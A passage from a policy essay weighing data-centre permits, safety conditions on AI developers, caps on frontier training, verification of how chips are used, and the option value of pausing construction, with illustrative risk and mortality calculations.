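A government could instead offer faster permits only to companies that accept conditions. California has begun to do this to address local effects. Mondaq's *California Enacts Comprehensive Regulatory Framework For Data Centers* (2026) describes a law that removes exemptions from environmental review for many data centres and creates a quicker review for projects that qualify. MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027* reports that the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, wants Congress to give faster federal permits and access to federal land only to sites that operate without public subsidies.

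These conditions concern electricity, water and money. Safety conditions might require the company to report dangerous incidents, protect its most capable models from theft, let outsiders test them, and stop training if a test found a specified ability. Trump's 2025 order already offers developers quicker reviews and federal land, so federal agencies would have something to bargain with.

Even good conditions might not reduce the risk enough. If a month's acceleration adds 0.08 percentage points of extinction risk, conditions that halved this would still leave about 3.3 million expected deaths, against perhaps 10,000 lives saved. To bring expected deaths below 10,000, the conditions would have to remove over 99.8% of the added risk.

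The calculation changes if the duties cover everything the company trains, including models trained at its older sites. For someone who puts the total risk from AI at 10%, the duties would then need to remove only a hundredth of that risk, or 0.1 percentage points, to more than offset the risk added by building faster. This is the best case for acceleration with conditions, in which the government in effect trades quick permits for safety measures it can't get otherwise. If Congress could require the same measures by law, it would get the same reduction without adding any risk.

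Congress may not be able to pass strict rules for data centres. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a much milder bill, under which states would consider making large data centres pay for grid upgrades, but Senate Democrats blocked it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

Permits are an awkward way to impose safety duties, because an agency grants a permit once, while the owner may change tenants and models every year. The permit holder may also be a landlord that trains no models. Duties placed on the developer would still apply when a model moves to another site. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts is revising a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models. They also describe a proposal from the business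 group Leadership Now Project to let the government halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

### Computing set aside for medicine, science or defence

Governments can provide computing for the uses they value. WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026) describes one example, New York's Empire AI, a public research institute with a supercomputer at the University at Buffalo. The highest earlier estimates were 22 megawatts for all American mammograms and another 22 for 1,000 arms factories. One 44-megawatt public site could therefore serve both, and it would be too small to fall under New York's pause even without an exemption. Biologists could use far more computing, but a government could decide how much to give them.

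Reserving computing for hospitals doesn't stop anyone else from training a frontier model, so it reduces risk only if the government also slows other data centre construction or stops speeding it up. It matters to the argument mainly because it shows that hospitals wouldn't suffer if the government did either.

A reserve can also fail if its categories are too broad. A frontier developer can truthfully call its training "research". If "mainly" means more than half, a 200-megawatt site could use 101 megawatts to read scans and store records, and the other 99 to train frontier models. Defence is the hardest category to control because it includes hacking tools and autonomous weapons as well as work schedules for welders, and secrecy would keep most outside inspectors away.

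### Limits on frontier training, and the companies' own proposals

A limit on frontier training would apply to the work that creates most of the new danger. A government could cap the computing used to train one model, or require a licence above a certain amount, and leave everyone free to run existing models. The mammography model described earlier took 3,312 chip-hours to train. An illustrative frontier run on 100,000 chips for 90 days would take 216 million chip-hours, about 65,000 times as many. A cap set at 1,000 times the mammography model's chip-hours would still stop the frontier run before it was 2% complete.

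The cap would mean losing any drugs that only a larger general-purpose model could help find. Specialised protein models might fit under the cap, so the size of the loss depends on whether general ability matters more in biology than specialised training.

The policy also relies on a clearer boundary between training and inference than exists. Developers now improve many models by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and reinforcing whatever worked, and most of the computing this takes resembles ordinary use. Better algorithms would weaken a fixed cap, too. If they became three times as efficient every year, then after two years the cap would allow a model that had once needed nine times as much computing as the cap permits. And a cap on training would not have stopped OpenAI's agents in July, because OpenAI had already trained them.

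Some companies have proposed pacing their own AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay, sets out three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company could see how it uses its models internally, which approval before release would not cover. But the company could limit what they see unless a law protects their access.

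Coordination is harder because nobody wants to slow down first. According to the findings in the U.S. Senate text, Amodei said earlier in 2026 that he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were also pausing. If every company waits for the others, none will slow down, even if all of them are sincere. Competition law may also discourage rivals from agreeing to hold back their products unless a government allows it.

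Pacing would keep more of the present benefits than a building moratorium, because a company that trained less could use its chips to serve customers. The company would also keep accumulating chips that it could use for training whenever it resumed. Meeting Hassabis's condition, that he would have to know the others had paused, would require checking how they use their chips.

### Checking what the chips are doing

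Reading a scan with AI and training a frontier model both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and the same chips can do either. An inspector walking through the building would see the same racks in either case. A promise to use a site for medicine therefore gives little assurance unless somebody can verify it for as long as the site operates.

A site's size is the easiest thing to check. The 20 chips that could read every American mammogram would take over 1,200 years to complete the illustrative frontier run, so nobody has to monitor a hospital's own servers. The thresholds in the new laws are much too high to rule out such a run at sites below them. At 1.1 kilowatts per chip, a site just under New York's 50 megawatts could finish it in about 200 days, and one just under 20 megawatts could finish it in about 16 months.

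For larger sites, inspectors could check the cables, since frontier training needs fast connections between chips. A site with slow connections between small groups of chips could analyse medical scans just as well but would be poorly suited to training a frontier model. The owner could rewire it later, so inspectors would have to return. Slow connections would also do little to stop someone running hundreds of separate agents.

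Operators could also record which customers used how many chips and for how long, and inspectors could rerun a random sample of jobs to check the records. This need not expose patients' names, because inspectors can learn a lot from the amount and pattern of computing without seeing the data. A determined cheat could split one training run among several accounts under different names, though each extra account would make it more likely that the cheat made a mistake or that someone informed on them.

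Current laws and bills mostly don't track what data centres are used for. The moratorium bill would let the Energy Department inspect sites and would require quarterly reports on matters including water, emissions, noise and wages, but not on which models anyone trains there. California's new reporting rules cover energy and water in similar detail. An official with all these reports would know how much electricity a site used, but not whether it was used by a cancer-screening service or a frontier developer.

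American export controls show how difficult it is even to keep track of where chips are. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department agents investigated it for months before the department put it on a trade blacklist in November. Nvidia says it will now require some overseas cloud companies to verify the location of its chips, but verifying a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Until the Commerce Department issued a new rule in November, Chinese developers could get around the controls by renting restricted chips in data centres outside China.

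Checks on frontier training have an advantage over checks on smuggling because only a few companies can afford the largest runs, which take months and involve many people who might disclose them. Inspectors could miss many small violations and still catch the runs that matter most.

### Removing the obstacles that more chips can't fix

Lonsdale backs health-care test zones, where a state would relax some of its rules so that clinics could try new ways of providing care, including with AI. These zones would address the delay he describes more directly than more data centres would, since he blames it on state law. If changes in rules, payment and hospital computer systems brought AI breast screening forward by a year across the United States, they would prevent at most about 1,100 deaths. Speeding up data-centre building by a year would prevent a hundredth as many if computing caused 1% of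 the delay.

The same approach could bring new drugs sooner. If recruiting patients faster shortened clinical trials by six months, the medicines in the earlier hypothetical example would prevent about 50,000 more deaths, compared with 8,300 from a year's faster data centre construction. Regulators would not have to lower the standard of evidence, because the time saved would come from filling the trials sooner.

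Test zones could remove obstacles to using the software but also make it hard to tell whether it helps patients. If every clinic in a zone adopted it at once, a later fall in deaths might have another cause, and patients could have unnecessary operations without anyone noticing a pattern. A state could avoid much of this by choosing at random which clinics start first and comparing them with those still waiting. Medical boards and the FDA would also have to be willing to end an experiment that was hurting people.

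Removing obstacles is harder in arms production, as the Army's troubled shell-body plant in Texas shows. Still, repairing that plant's machinery, unlike building a new data centre, would raise output. Longer contracts might persuade suppliers to expand, although people would still disagree about whether more shells are a good thing.

### What a year's wait is worth

Several of these policies involve waiting. Simple comparisons of benefit and risk leave out option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. For example, suppose a project yields a benefit of 10 in each of two years but causes a loss of 1,000 if a suspected danger is real. The chance that the danger is real is q, and waiting one year would reveal whether it is.

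If q is the chance that the project is unsafe, building now yields 20 − 1,000q on average. Waiting gives up the first year's benefit, but the project is then built only if it is safe, which yields 10(1 − q) on average. Waiting is better when q is above 1/99, or about 1%. If q is 1.5%, building now passes a simple test of benefit against risk because it yields 5 on average, but waiting yields 9.85.

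The result depends on the builder learning something during the year. If the builder learns nothing, waiting only loses a year's benefit, and the best choice is to build at once when q is below 2% and never to build when it is above 2%. The table shows the cases where the builder learns something but not everything. It assumes that there are no false alarms during the year and that the builder goes ahead if no danger appears.

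| Chance that the year reveals a real danger | Build at once | Wait a year | Never build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | q below 1% | q above 1% | Never the best choice |
| 75% | q below 1.3% | q from 1.3% to 3.9% | q above 3.9% |
| 50% or less | q below 2% | Never the best choice | q above 2% |

Waiting a year looks bad under the two-year limit because it takes up half of the project's life. With 20 years of benefits, waiting is the best choice when q is above about 1.2%, if the year is certain to reveal a danger. Even if the year would reveal a danger only a tenth of the time, waiting is the best choice when q is between about 12% and 21%.

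The stakes in the data-centre dispute are more lopsided than 10 against 1,000. Suppose a year's delay leads to 10,000 deaths and the danger is extinction, with a 1% chance of discovering the danger in time during that year. Waiting still saves more lives than it loses if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 1 in 8,200. If AI could prevent nearly all deaths, the delay would instead lead to about 60 million deaths. Even with a 10% chance of discovering the danger in time, waiting would then be worthwhile only if the chance that the danger is real exceeded roughly 7%.

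How much researchers would learn during a pause depends on what work continues. If only construction paused, developers could keep training models on the chips they have. Researchers would see new models and their failures, but the world would also be exposed to them. If training paused, researchers could study existing models more thoroughly, but their findings might not apply to the next generation. Bostrom prefers a late pause to an early one for this reason. Researchers would mostly learn about water and power lines from a pause like New York's.

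### What can be undone

An operator can switch off a data centre in minutes, and other users can buy its chips and electricity. But a trained model is a file, and if its developer publishes it or a thief copies it, anyone with enough chips can run it and no government can be sure of deleting every copy. Other researchers may also be able to repeat a method once they know it works. Decisions to train and release a dangerous model therefore need the most caution, which is a reason to prefer limits on training to limits on building data centres.

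Switching off a data centre is harder financially and politically than it is technically. A company that has borrowed billions for a site loses money every day the chips are idle, and a town that has cut its property tax because of the data centre will want it to stay open. Construction in 2026 is putting many companies and towns in this position, and they will argue against a shutdown even if the evidence changes. The harm from delay can't be fully undone either, because patients who die waiting for a treatment don't benefit when it arrives.

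Governments also need to be able to end a pause, or they lose the option to build later that the pause was meant to preserve. Maine's bill had a fixed end date. The federal bill would keep the moratorium in place until Congress enacted a set of labour, environmental and AI laws, over a veto if necessary, so it could continue for years after researchers had shown that a particular kind of site was safe. Having the pause expire on a set date unless Congress renews it would avoid that, but would also let the industry simply wait for it to end.
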